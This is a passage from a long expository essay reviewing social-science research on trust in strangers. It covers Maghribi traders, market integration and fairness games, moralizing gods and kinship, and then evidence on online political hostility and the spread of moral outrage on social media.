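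In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replies to Edwards and Ogilvie that he never denied that the traders used courts, only that courts could keep distant agents honest. In the sources they cite, he finds only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. At most ten of at least 550 partners and agents were Muslim, although Jews and Muslims cooperated in many other ways. In Genoa, by contrast, foreigners and people from nearby towns made up a third of those in long-distance trade in the early 1190s. Greif also reports that about 15% of the content of the Maghribis' letters concerns the conduct of other traders. An earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reports that legal activity of every kind makes up less than 1% of the documents' content.

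These percentages may exaggerate the importance of reputation, because letters are more likely to contain gossip than records of lawsuits. But many Jewish court records also survive in the Geniza. They mostly concern marriages, divorces and inheritances, so lost records are unlikely to be the only reason that disputes about agents are rare. Muslim court records were less likely to be kept in a synagogue, so the lack of evidence about agent disputes in Muslim courts is harder to interpret.

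The two sides are now closer than their language suggests. Greif points out that Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the main method of enforcement in 2008, but wrote in 2012 that the evidence couldn't settle its relative importance. In the 2012 article, they also accept that a loose web of trusted associates helped enforce contracts, though it was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. Goldberg's (2012) history of the Geniza merchants also describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

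One dispute involved both the courts and reputation. A merchant in Fustat had gone to court several times over his agent in Tunisia, without success. He asked the court to repeat his claim and threatened that, if it did not, he would tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the agent had done. The agent complained that people who owed him money were now withholding it.

Maghribi merchants on opposite sides of the Mediterranean depended on stories about one another's character. Letters carried those stories much further than conversation could, but the merchants still followed the old rule of avoiding known cheats. They rarely used outsiders as agents, so the case is weak evidence that people learned to trust strangers in general.

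### Markets and fairness

We can learn little from merchants' honesty about how people behave when they are beyond the reach of courts and gossip. Henrich and thirteen co-authors (2010) tested this with anonymous one-shot games in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They wanted to compare the old-rule explanation of kindness to strangers with an alternative explanation, that growing societies developed new norms for dealing with strangers, which people learn and adopt as their own motives.

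If the alternative is right, people who depend more on markets should be fairer to anonymous partners. The researchers measured this dependence by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or caught. That share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% among workers in Accra and residents of Missouri. The study included 2,148 people from 15 populations, with stakes worth a day's local wage.

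Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third game in which an onlooker can punish unfairness. Suppose the first player has $100 and gives the second player $10. The onlooker, who starts with $50, can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first player. An onlooker who cares only about money would never do this.

In all three games, offers were higher in communities where people bought more of their food. For each 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories purchased, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher, after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. If the relationship is linear, people in a community that buys all its food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people in one that buys none.

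Christians and Muslims offered about 6 to 10 points more than other players, although the estimate for the dictator game was less certain. The comparison depends heavily on five of the fifteen populations, because in the other ten at least 97% of the participants belonged to one of these religions. People in larger communities punished more, as the researchers had predicted, since punishment there has to make up for the weaker effect of reputation.

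These differences are hard to explain if everyone applies the same ancient rule to strangers. Defenders of this view could reply that the rule adjusts to experience, and that people who use markets have learned to expect good treatment from strangers. This is reasonable, but it would mean the response is not fixed.

The games may also have measured how well people knew the customs of cash dealings. Henrich and his co-authors argue that players who know nothing about a partner must rely on local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. Perhaps the Ju/'hoansi were stingy in economic games but generous in daily life because they had few such norms.

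The connection between markets and fairness seems robust. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reports that two projects found it across 24 societies. Whether markets cause fairness is less clear, since fair-minded people might move to places with markets. Evidence from 57 Ethiopian communities counts against the migration explanation, because customary land rights there discourage people from moving. But even without migration, markets may spread more easily where people are already fair.

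### Gods who watch

Belief in a god who sees and punishes every theft could extend people's ordinary fear of being caught to situations where no human could find out.

Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, tested this idea with people in Vanuatu, Fiji, Brazil, Mauritius, Russia and Tanzania. They used a random allocation game in which each player divided 30 coins between two cups. One cup might hold money for the player and the other money for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup, then rolled a die that determined whether the coin should go into that cup or the other. Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so cheating was easy. But honest players would put about half the coins in each cup on average, so researchers could detect cheating across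 a group.

The University of British Columbia's announcement, *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, reports that players gave more to strangers of their own religion when they rated their god as more moralistic, knowledgeable and punishing. Belief in a god who gives rewards could not explain the result. In *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), Martin Lang and colleagues extended the research to 2,228 people. Players who saw their gods as more watchful and punishing favoured their own community less and gave more to distant people of the same religion. The results for people of other religions varied by place.

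Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so communities that teach people to fear a god may also teach them to be fair in other ways. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* describes an experiment that varied what players had in mind. Players gave more than a control group when they were thinking about both a needy recipient and supernatural punishment. Neither had a clear effect alone, but the sample was small.

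Concern for reputation may do more to sustain cooperation than fear of divine punishment. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment* on a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities in north-western China. People in small, stable communities gave more than people in large, less stable ones. This supports the ordinary account of reputation and suggests that norms of fairness don't fully make up for the loss of familiar neighbours.

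Even if fear of gods makes people fairer today, it may not have helped the first large societies to form. In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used a databank of historical societies to conclude that moralising gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues objected that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. This is a serious error because societies without writing leave few traces of their beliefs and also tend to be smaller. The conclusion no longer held when the critics removed the assumption, and Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021.

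Several members of the team then published new analyses with more detailed measures of belief. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Peter Turchin and colleagues again found that moralizing religious beliefs did not drive the growth of complex societies. They argue that warfare encouraged both. But a belief may be much older than its earliest record, so its place in the sequence remains uncertain.

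### Weaker ties to relatives

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz et al., 2019) argues that people may become more willing to trust strangers when they depend less on their relatives. In late antiquity and the Middle Ages, the Western Church banned marriage between cousins and discouraged other practices that held extended families together. Cousin marriage keeps property and obligations inside a family. When people have to marry outsiders, they form ties with other families and may find it harder to rely on a single clan.

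Schulz and colleagues found that populations with longer exposure to the medieval Western Church had weaker kinship institutions and were more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. They found similar patterns between countries and between regions within Europe. They also compared children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country but whose parents came from different places.

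The economist Benjamin Enke finds in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019) that people in societies with tight kinship tend to favour and trust their own group and to value loyalty to it. People in societies with looser kinship are more likely to apply the same moral rules to everyone. Each approach may suit its own setting. A villager whose cousins will avenge a theft has good reason to deal with cousins, while someone who relies on courts and hired workers gains more from being able to trust outsiders.

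Both projects measure historical kinship with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection that reduces anthropologists' descriptions of whole societies to a few numerical codes. Researchers must then match these societies to modern populations, which introduces further error. Duman Bahrami-Rad, Anke Becker and Joseph Henrich defend the atlas in *Tabulated nonsense?* (2021) by showing that its entries correlate with modern survey answers from descendants of the same groups. The entries are therefore informative, but the correlation does not show that kinship caused the psychological differences.

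Causation could also run the other way, since people who can rely on courts, markets and strangers have less need of a clan. The Church also did not expand at random, and the places it reached early may already have differed in ways that encouraged trust. Comparing regions within a country removes some of these differences, but neighbouring regions share so much history that they are not fully independent tests. The children of immigrants provide better evidence, because they live under the same courts as their classmates. But parents pass on much besides attitudes to kinship, so this comparison gives clearer evidence that culture persists than of which part of culture matters.

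### How far psychology has to change

Millions of people now trade with strangers, which contradicts the strongest form of the mismatch hypothesis, that people can't cooperate well with strangers because their minds are suited to small bands. How fairly people play anonymous games also varies with the economy they live in. Genetic change is unlikely to explain most of this variation, because people can adopt a market or a religion within a few generations. The differences are much easier to explain if people learn norms from those around them.

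It is still plausible that many successful institutions work by giving people information or incentives that life among acquaintances once gave them. The judge in the law-merchant model tells traders whom to avoid, and a ban on a whole town makes a stranger's neighbours responsible for his conduct. Neither arrangement would be necessary if people needed only to hear that honesty benefits everyone. The best evidence of a new motive is fairness in games where no one can be punished, though habits learned from repeated dealings could produce some of it.

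Historians are also most likely to study successful institutions. Merchants who lost everything at a badly run fair may have left no letters, so the history of trade makes the adjustment to dealing with strangers look easier than it was. Even in Champagne it was slow. The fair-wardens were first recorded in 1174, but the evidence that they could confiscate goods and imprison debtors dates from nearly a century later. Institutions can eventually adapt old rules to a new setting or teach people different ones, but merchants at the early fairs had to decide whom to trust before that happened.

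## Whether going online makes political discussion hostile

Medieval merchants had generations to develop courts for dealing with strangers, but political discussion moved onto social media within about two decades. People there often argue without seeing the other person's face or knowing their name, and many find the arguments nasty. A popular explanation is that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation, so people who would be civil in person lose their temper online.

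In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) broke this explanation into testable claims. They defined political hostility as the use of intimidation in political discussions, and used the term "hostility gap" for the finding that people rate online political discussion as more hostile than offline discussion.

### Three mismatch claims and a rival

Online discussion differs from face-to-face conversation in at least four ways. People can't see each other's faces or hear each other's tone of voice, they can hide who they are, they can easily leave one community for another, and far more people can read what they write, sometimes years later. These features might make people behave worse (the change claim), attract hostile people (the selection claim), or lead readers to see hostility the writer didn't intend (the perception claim).

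The rival explanation, the connectivity hypothesis, doesn't require online discussion to affect anyone's mind. It holds that the same people are hostile everywhere, but that many more others see them online. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Change | Some people who are rarely hostile offline are hostile online, but few are hostile only offline |
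| Selection | Hostile people discuss politics more online than offline |
| Perception | The same message seems more hostile online |
| Connectivity | People see many more attacks on strangers online, but only slightly more on themselves and their friends |

The explanations also differ on motives. Some people intimidate others to gain status, and they have reason to do so in any setting. If people are hostile online mostly because they accidentally lose their temper, a desire for status should predict online hostility less well than offline hostility. Bor and Petersen measured this desire with a questionnaire on status-driven risk taking, with questions such as whether people would enjoy fame and power even at a high risk of assassination.

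The eight studies had 8,434 participants in the United States, where politics is polarised and trust is low, and in Denmark, where the opposite is true.

### How people behave in both settings

Americans and Danes both rated online political discussions as much more hostile than offline ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated online discussions at 0.57 and offline discussions at 0.38, while Danes rated them at 0.65 and 0.34. The gap was 0.61 standard deviations in the United States and 1.1 in Denmark.

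People's reports of their own conduct showed no such gap. Three surveys asked how often respondents made political comments that they later regretted or that others could find offensive or threatening. Average hostility was 0.07, 0.06 and 0.13 online, and 0.07, 0.07 and 0.16 offline. Offline hostility explained 64 to 79% of the variance in online hostility, so how hostile people were face to face strongly predicted how hostile they were online.

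This correlation alone can't refute the claim that people become more hostile online. If everyone were twice as hostile online, offline hostility would still predict online hostility perfectly. The similar averages are stronger evidence against the claim, because a general increase would have raised the online average. People who reported no hostility offline also reported almost none online.

Status-seeking predicted hostility about equally well online and offline. In the first American survey, people at the top of the status-seeking scale scored 0.29 higher on hostility than people at the bottom in both settings. In Denmark the difference was 0.40 online and 0.44 offline. Bor and Petersen's online appendix reports a similar test with people who have trouble controlling their emotions. They were about as hostile offline as online, whereas they should be especially hostile online if screens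 make anger harder to control.

Most respondents in the first two surveys reported no hostility, which could have inflated the correlations. In a fourth study, 770 Americans therefore answered questions about a wider range of behaviour, from making fun of opponents to threatening them. Only about a fifth reported no hostility. Average hostility was again equal online and offline, and the correlation between people's online and offline hostility was 0.84.

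People could report as much hostility online as offline and still be hostile in a larger share of their online discussions. This may have happened in the first American survey and the Danish one, where people discussed politics less often online than offline but reported about as much hostility there. The fourth study makes this less likely, because its respondents discussed politics about equally often in both settings and were no more hostile online.

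### Who takes part

Status-seekers discussed politics more than other people did, but they showed no preference for doing so online. In the first two surveys, peaceful people discussed politics less online than offline. As a result, the chance that a discussion partner had an above-average desire for status rose from 52% offline to 59% online in the United States, and from 56% to 62% in Denmark.

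Peaceful people rarely discussed politics with strangers or opponents, whether online or offline. Online, they mainly had fewer discussions with friends and people who agreed with them. They may therefore dislike discussing politics there, and these details don't support the idea that hostile users drive them away. The fourth study found no such difference between online and offline discussion, although it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed people's habits. The selection effect is therefore small and uncertain, and it differs from the popular idea that the internet attracts bullies.

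### How the same words read

To test the perception claim, Bor and Petersen first asked people how often they got stuck in political arguments they wanted to leave, dwelt on them afterwards, or received an apology for an offence. Danes reported slightly worse experiences offline than online, and Americans reported no difference. The American result deserves little weight because answers to the different questions were barely correlated.

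The fifth study was an experiment in which 1,317 Americans read four hostile political messages, each imagined as a comment made at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public forum. Participants found the messages no more offensive online than in person. They were paying attention to the content, since they rated a message attacking immigrants as much more offensive than one opposing abortion.

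This is good evidence that people don't judge the same words more harshly just because they appear online, but much weaker evidence about whether losing tone of voice and facial expressions causes misunderstandings. Participants read the dinner-party remark as text too, so in neither setting could they hear whether the speaker was joking or see an apologetic smile. The experiment therefore could not have detected an effect of losing these cues.

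Two further experiments imitated discussions on Facebook. In the sixth study, people who had described themselves as hostile wrote somewhat more hostile comments than others did. In the seventh, 1,640 people had to match the tone of a post about immigration. Their comments were on average 11 percentage points less hostile than the post, and status-seekers were no more likely than others to write something more hostile than the post. Bor and Petersen take this as evidence that status-seekers are hostile on purpose. The result more directly shows that status-seekers can control their tone when asked, but they may still lose their temper in a real quarrel.

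### How many people see a hostile remark

Connectivity could expose people to more hostility online than in person even if they are equally rude in both settings. Suppose that 20 of a town's 1,000 residents are hostile and the rest are polite. Each week, each hostile resident insults someone once in person, in front of five other residents, and once online, in a post that 200 residents read. The in-person insults are overheard 100 times a week in total and the posts are read 4,000 times, so the average resident overhears one insult every ten weeks but reads four every week.

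But polite remarks also reach more people online. If every post had 200 readers, residents would see more insults, but insults wouldn't make up a larger share of what they read. Connectivity can explain why online discussion seems more hostile only if people judge hostility partly by the number of hostile remarks they see, or if hostile remarks reach more people than polite ones.

There is some evidence that more hostile users reach more people. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked survey answers to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021. The more hostile users posted more often and had more friends and followers. They also tended to know more about politics and take more interest in it. However, the measure of hostility partly reflects how political a post is. The results make greater reach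 plausible, but they don't show how many people read hostile posts, since followers may not see every post.

Bor and Petersen's eighth study tested the connectivity hypothesis by asking Danes and Americans how often they saw attacks on various people. The table shows how much higher the answers were for online discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Target of the attack | United States | Denmark |
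|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Friends | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The respondent | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The connectivity hypothesis predicts this pattern. It is clear in Denmark, but the differences in the United States are small compared with the American hostility gap of 0.19. Connectivity may therefore explain only part of the American gap, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different.

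### Thirty countries and Danish court records

In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents. In every country, people who were hostile online tended to be hostile offline too. An increase of one standard deviation in offline hostility went with an increase of 0.77 in online hostility. Status-seeking also predicted online hostility in every country, though less strongly.

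Users met more hostility in less democratic and less economically equal countries. Swedes saw attacks on people like themselves less than once a month on average, while Turks saw two or three a month. The United States was near the middle. The same large platforms operate in many of these countries, so their design can't easily explain the differences. They may be partly because less democratic countries had more status-seekers and more young men, who were consistently the most hostile group.

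These surveys still depend on what people remember and admit. Bor and Petersen argue that this affects the comparison only if people are less honest about one setting than the other. Some evidence suggests that the answers are informative, since people who reported more hostility also posted more tweets that software classified as toxic or hateful, although the correlations were only about 0.3. Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*, describes a follow-up to the 30-country survey that used a virtual dice game to check whether people were hiding bad behaviour and found no sign that they were. But these checks don't include recordings of face-to-face arguments. If people forget a sharp remark at dinner more easily than a written one, the surveys underestimate offline hostility, and if they barely notice their own rudeness when typing, the surveys miss the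 change that the mismatch explanation predicts.

Administrative records avoid some of these problems. *The offline roots of online hostility* (Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, 2024) linked the tweets of 4,931 Danes to government registers. People with more criminal verdicts or more time in foster care were more hostile on Twitter. People with better school grades or higher-status parents were also more hostile, because they were more engaged in politics.

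The Danish records support the view that much online hostility comes from lasting differences between people. Both these records and the correlations in the 30-country survey mainly concern which people are more hostile than others. If being online made everyone ruder, that ranking would not change, so the evidence against a general increase in hostility comes mostly from the similar averages in the earlier surveys.

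### Bad moods and bad examples

An experiment published four years before Bor and Petersen's article supports a very different conclusion. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) recruited people online for a quiz followed by a discussion. Half got an easy quiz and half got a hard one meant to put them in a bad mood. One word puzzle was "PAPHY" in the easy version and "DEANYON" in the hard one. Everyone then read an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primaries and wrote at least one comment. For half of the participants, the first three comments under the article were already abusive.

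The researchers counted a comment as trolling if it included such things as swearing or personal attacks. The table shows the share of participants' comments that met this definition:

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Civil comments first | 35% | 49% |
| Abusive comments first | 47% | 68% |

Cheng and colleagues also examined more than 16 million comments on the news site CNN.com. One in four comments that users flagged for abuse came from someone with no earlier record of it. Flags on a person's latest comments elsewhere, and on earlier comments in the same discussion, predicted trolling better than the person's longer history did.

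The experiment is strong evidence that a person's situation affects their behavior, because the researchers controlled both the quiz and the comments. But it can't show that being online matters, because everyone was online. Someone who had a humiliating day at work might react in much the same way to three rude guests at a dinner party. The CNN.com analysis also left out banned users and those whose comments had all been deleted, so it provides little evidence about how much of the abuse comes from habitual offenders.

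These findings are compatible with the surveys if personality largely determines who is often hostile and circumstances determine when. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove all the major shifts in hostility on American Twitter during the 2020 election year. The events drew in users who weren't already disposed to be hostile, so a fixed group of aggressive people can't account for all the hostility.

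The experiment is also in tension with the idea that going online only makes existing hostility more visible. If abusive comments encourage more abuse, and each one has more readers online, some of those readers should become more hostile. The surveys found no overall increase in hostility, but they averaged over every site and discussion that people used, so they could have missed an increase in particular comment sections if people were calmer elsewhere.

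### Names and anonymity

In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German site and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This complicates the explanation people often give for online hostility, that anonymous commenters have no reputation to lose.

Rost and colleagues attribute this to the commenters' motives. Someone who attacks a politician for corruption usually believes she is defending a norm, so she feels no shame and has no reason to hide her identity. Signing the comment also makes it more credible and lets people who agree with her give her credit. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage aggression if the people whose opinions matter to the commenter admire aggression.

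The commenters chose whether to give their names, so the comparison can't show whether signing made people angry or angry people were more willing to sign. Petition sites also attract people with a public cause, who may behave differently from people who send insults for amusement. Bor and Petersen cite a study that found anonymous political forums more hostile than forums where people used their names.

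A rule that applies to everyone gives better evidence because commenters can't choose whether to identify themselves. From 2007 to 2012, for example, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities. Rost and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the effect of compulsory names depended on the type of user, including how often they commented. Other studies they review found that anonymity increased aggression only when people were competing, or that it led to more criticism but no more aggression. Anonymity probably makes some people more hostile in some settings, but these results don't justify treating it as the main cause of online hostility.

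### Versions of the claim that remain open

The strongest evidence is against the most popular version of the mismatch explanation, that going online turns large numbers of otherwise civil people hostile. This version predicts that people behave differently online than offline, but Bor and Petersen looked for that difference several times and didn't find it. Their studies are also evidence against the claim that hostile people prefer online discussion. The claim that people perceive more hostility online fails when the written words are identical, but whether the loss of voices and faces makes discussion seem more hostile remains untested.

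More specific versions of the mismatch hypothesis could still be true. Bor and Petersen compared online and offline discussion as a whole, and they point out that different features of online discussion may have opposite effects. The speed of online exchanges could make people more hostile, while the presence of many readers makes them more careful. A platform that kept the speed and removed the readers might then increase hostility, even though the surveys found no such change for online discussion overall. To test this, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time and observe what people write and say.

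These comparisons would also miss a lasting change. If years of online argument have made people ruder everywhere, they would now be equally rude online and offline. Bor and colleagues acknowledge that some people may become radicalised online and then turn hostile offline. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to follow people over time, preferably starting before they joined a platform.

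Connectivity may also involve another kind of mismatch. Bor and Petersen use "mismatch" for the online setting's effects on people's minds, but here only the consequences of a habit would have changed. Someone who bullies others to gain status could once intimidate only the people within earshot. The same habit can now upset thousands of readers, even if the bully is no angrier than before. But the harm falls on the readers, and the habit may still serve the bully well.

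The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Showing people each other's faces would help if they lose empathy online, but it would do little about people who are just as hostile in person. Bor and Petersen suggest making hostile people's posts less visible and strengthening norms of civility. They would leave enforcement mainly to platforms and trained moderators, because users who police each other's manners may start new quarrels about what counts as acceptable.

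## Moral outrage on social media

Many people who attack a stranger online believe they are defending a norm. Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral violation that moves people to condemn or punish whoever is responsible. A community without it would struggle to enforce its norms, so widespread outrage online doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. Showing a mismatch requires finding harm that outrage causes online but did not cause among acquaintances.

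### What outrage does in a small group

Suppose a villager catches the milkman watering down the milk and shouts at him in the street. He is less likely to do it again, and everyone who hears her learns that cheats get shamed in public. But he may hit her or spread stories about her. Her neighbours will get undiluted milk without taking that risk, so it isn't obvious why she should be the one to speak up.

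Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people who rebuke wrongdoers can earn trust. They reason that the same incentives that lead people to cooperate, such as the prospect of meeting again, also give them a reason to make others cooperate. Trustworthy people therefore tend to lose less by punishing, which makes a rebuke a fairly reliable sign that someone can be trusted. In Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage*, supporters of this theory suggest that men who condemn sexism may be showing women that they can be trusted not to be sexist themselves.

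A hypothetical example shows why the risk matters. Suppose being trusted is worth 3 points, and speaking up takes 1 point from a trustworthy villager and 4 from an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy villager gains overall by speaking up, so the neighbours can take a rebuke as evidence of good character. If those losses fell to a quarter of their size, to 0.25 and 1, both villagers would gain, and a rebuke would no longer be evidence of who could be trusted.

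### How digital media might change outrage

Crockett (2017), in *Moral outrage in the digital age*, proposed that digital media could change outrage at several points, from the events that provoke it to its effects on society:

| | Among acquaintances | On digital media |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Offences that people see or hear about through gossip | More offences, in more emotional form |
| Costs to the speaker | Effort, possible retaliation, and distress at the offender's suffering | Lower |
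| Rewards to the speaker | A good name among neighbours | Likes and shares, often from many people |
| Benefits to society | Offenders may reform, and others take warning | Lower |

Social media changes what triggers outrage because platforms have different aims from people who gossip. Crockett argues that gossip served to spread news about whom to trust, whereas platforms earn money from advertising and so promote whatever people are most likely to share, even if it is false. Outrage seems to help posts spread. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier research on Twitter in which each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. If those increases multiply, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than a similar tweet with none. But tweets with these words may also differ in other ways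 that make people share them.

Social media lowers the risk of expressing outrage because, as Crockett says in Thrive Global's *A Yale neuroscientist on outrage in the social media age*, criticising someone in a tweet is less dangerous than confronting them in person. Online rewards may also make expressing outrage a habit. The Christian Science Monitor's *How digital media fuels moral outrage* quotes Crockett's point that habits form more easily when rewards arrive unpredictably, as likes do.

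The claim about society is the hardest to test. The invented numbers suggest one way the benefit could shrink, since a rebuke that anyone can make safely is poor evidence of character. Readers who still trusted people for condemning others would be relying on a cue that no longer worked. A rebuke may also reach thousands of people who agree with it but never reach the offender. Crockett's model is a set of hypotheses, and later research has tested the parts about rewards and triggers much more thoroughly than the part about society.

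### Condemning when nobody can see

If people condemn others partly to look trustworthy, they should have less reason to do it when nobody will know they did it. Jordan and Rand tested this with anonymous games. One player received 30 cents and could give half to a second player. A third player rated their outrage at a first player who had kept all the money. Some of these third players also had a chance to share money with someone else.

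Sharing money is better evidence of trustworthiness than condemning someone who didn't share. People who have had a chance to share therefore have less to gain from condemning others, because observers can judge them by what they did with their own money. They also expressed less outrage in anonymous games, where the chance to share should make no difference because there is no observer. Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, outrage averaged 30.2 out of 100 among those who had a chance to share and 35.2 among those who didn't. In four experiments with 6,076 people, third players could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish player. Of those who had a chance to share, 27% paid, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

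People who kept their own money may simply have felt hypocritical about condemning someone else for doing the same. To test this, Jordan and Rand invited the participants in one experiment back about two weeks later and gave them all a chance to share. The earlier effect on anger was stronger among people who now kept the money, but it also appeared among those who shared it. The results for punishment were too imprecise to settle the question.

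Jordan and Rand conclude that many people follow a heuristic of behaving as if their reputation is at stake. In support of this, the chance to share influenced anonymous punishment more among people who were less inclined to deliberate, although outrage did not show this pattern. They think the heuristic is sensible because checking for hidden observers takes effort and people distrust anyone who seems to calculate before doing the right thing. A person who applies the rule in an anonymous game loses only 5 cents at most and avoids having to check every time. The effect in the experiments is small, and most of the outrage remains unexplained.

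The rule suits social media better than it suits these games. Someone who posts under their own name has an audience, usually a much larger one than any villager had. If they condemn others to improve their reputation, they may well succeed, and any harm would fall mainly on the people they condemn. *Punitive but Discerning*, which covers eight studies of 15,472 Americans, finds that concern for reputation can lead people to punish even when it is unclear whether the target deserves it, but doesn't make them less sensitive to the difference between clear and unclear cases.

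### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline passenger whose forcible removal from an overbooked plane caused a public outcry. They used 26,000 tweets that people had labelled to train software to recognise outrage.

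When a user's outraged tweets got twice as much feedback as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This estimate controls for how much the user normally tweeted and how much feedback their other tweets received. Feedback above the previous week's average predicted more outrage in both groups, which fits Crockett's idea about unpredictable rewards. Feedback below that average predicted less outrage in only one group, perhaps because people notice a burst of likes more easily than a lack of them.

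An effect of 2–3% is small, but it may underestimate how much people learn over time. Feedback had less effect on users who had been tweeting for longer, so some of them may have made larger adjustments before the study began. Prominent users can also receive many times their usual feedback.

Users whose contacts were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, even after the researchers took account of the users' own politics. These users also responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see what their network approved of. But angry people may choose extreme contacts, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 120 people.

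Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. Nine of the tweets expressed outrage in the outrage network, and none did in the neutral network. Participants then chose 30 times between posting a tweet expressing outrage and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, participants in the outrage network favoured outrage by odds of about five to one, while those in the neutral network favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. When tweets expressing outrage earned more likes, participants in both networks gradually chose more of them.

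In the second experiment, the neutral network gave more likes to neutral tweets, and its participants learned to post those instead. So the same ability to learn from approval can lead people to express more or less outrage, depending on what others reward. This is some evidence against blaming online outrage on a fixed instinct. The experiments can't show how much people want likes in ordinary life, because the researchers gave participants a reason to pursue them. They also measured what people posted, and someone can post an outraged tweet without feeling outraged.

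### How angry other people seem

People reading a social media post have to guess what its writer feels. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023), researchers contacted Twitter users within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged they had been when they wrote it. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. In three studies, their estimates were about 0.6 points higher than the writers' own ratings on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

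The gap between the anger readers perceive and the anger writers report could arise because readers misjudge the words, because writers put more anger into their words than they feel, or because writers play down their anger when a university account asks them about it. The result compares readers with writers, so it is compatible with Bor and Petersen's finding that people judge the same written message no more harshly online than offline. Nobody in these studies judged the anger behind a spoken remark, so the error may be just as common offline.

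Small errors about individuals can still distort a reader's picture of a whole group. In another experiment, Brady and colleagues showed 600 people one of two sets of tweets. The writers had reported equal outrage in both sets, but earlier readers had overestimated it much more in one. People who saw that set thought the whole network was angrier. A separate experiment found that such tweets also made the network seem more extreme, more hostile to political opponents and more accepting of outrage. Since people tend to express what they think their network accepts, overestimating other people's anger could lead them to express more anger themselves.

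### Five thousand rebukes

Outrage can do harm even when everyone correctly judges the offence and the offender's feelings. Rebukes can each be reasonable and still add up to far too much, like the bags of clothes that strangers sent to the family after the house fire. Suppose an offence deserves ten units of rebuke, and each person who hears of it adds one. In a village where ten people hear of it, the offender gets what he deserves. If 5,000 people read about it online and each add one unit, he gets 500 times what he deserves.

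A better rule would be to add a unit only if the total is still below ten. If readers arrive one at a time and can see every earlier rebuke, the total stops at ten, however many readers there are. But writing takes time. If 50 readers arrive each minute and each takes a minute to write a reply, about 60 will have started before the tenth rebuke appears, so the total will be about 60.

People may also disagree about how much punishment the offence deserves. Suppose that replies appear instantly and each reader posts at most one rebuke. If 4,900 readers think ten rebukes are enough and 100 think 200 are due, the majority will stop once there are ten, but the minority will continue until each of them has posted one. The total is then between 100 and 110, even though 98% of readers wanted it to stop at ten.

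| Rule | Total from ten villagers | Total from 5,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Always add one | 10 | 5,000 |
| Add one if the visible total is too small | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with a minute's delay | 10 | About 60 |
| The same, with 100 strict readers | 10 | 100–110 |

The village total is ten in every row because only ten people are there to speak. Villagers had no need to keep count, so a simple rule of speaking up could work well for them. Online, people would have to count how many others had already spoken and hold back once there were enough, but they may instead join in more as the total grows. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* finds that people feel more punitive when they believe that others share their condemnation. It suggests that a small group of condemners could attract others until the punishment exceeded the best level.

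Observers notice when a crowd has gone too far. In six studies with more than 3,300 participants, Stanford psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed people an offensive post followed by angry replies (Association for Psychological Science, *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral*). People approved of a single rebuke, but ten rebukes made the commenters look like a mob, as Discover's *Bad mobs of good people* puts it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) reports that the effect occurred even when the target was a white supremacist.

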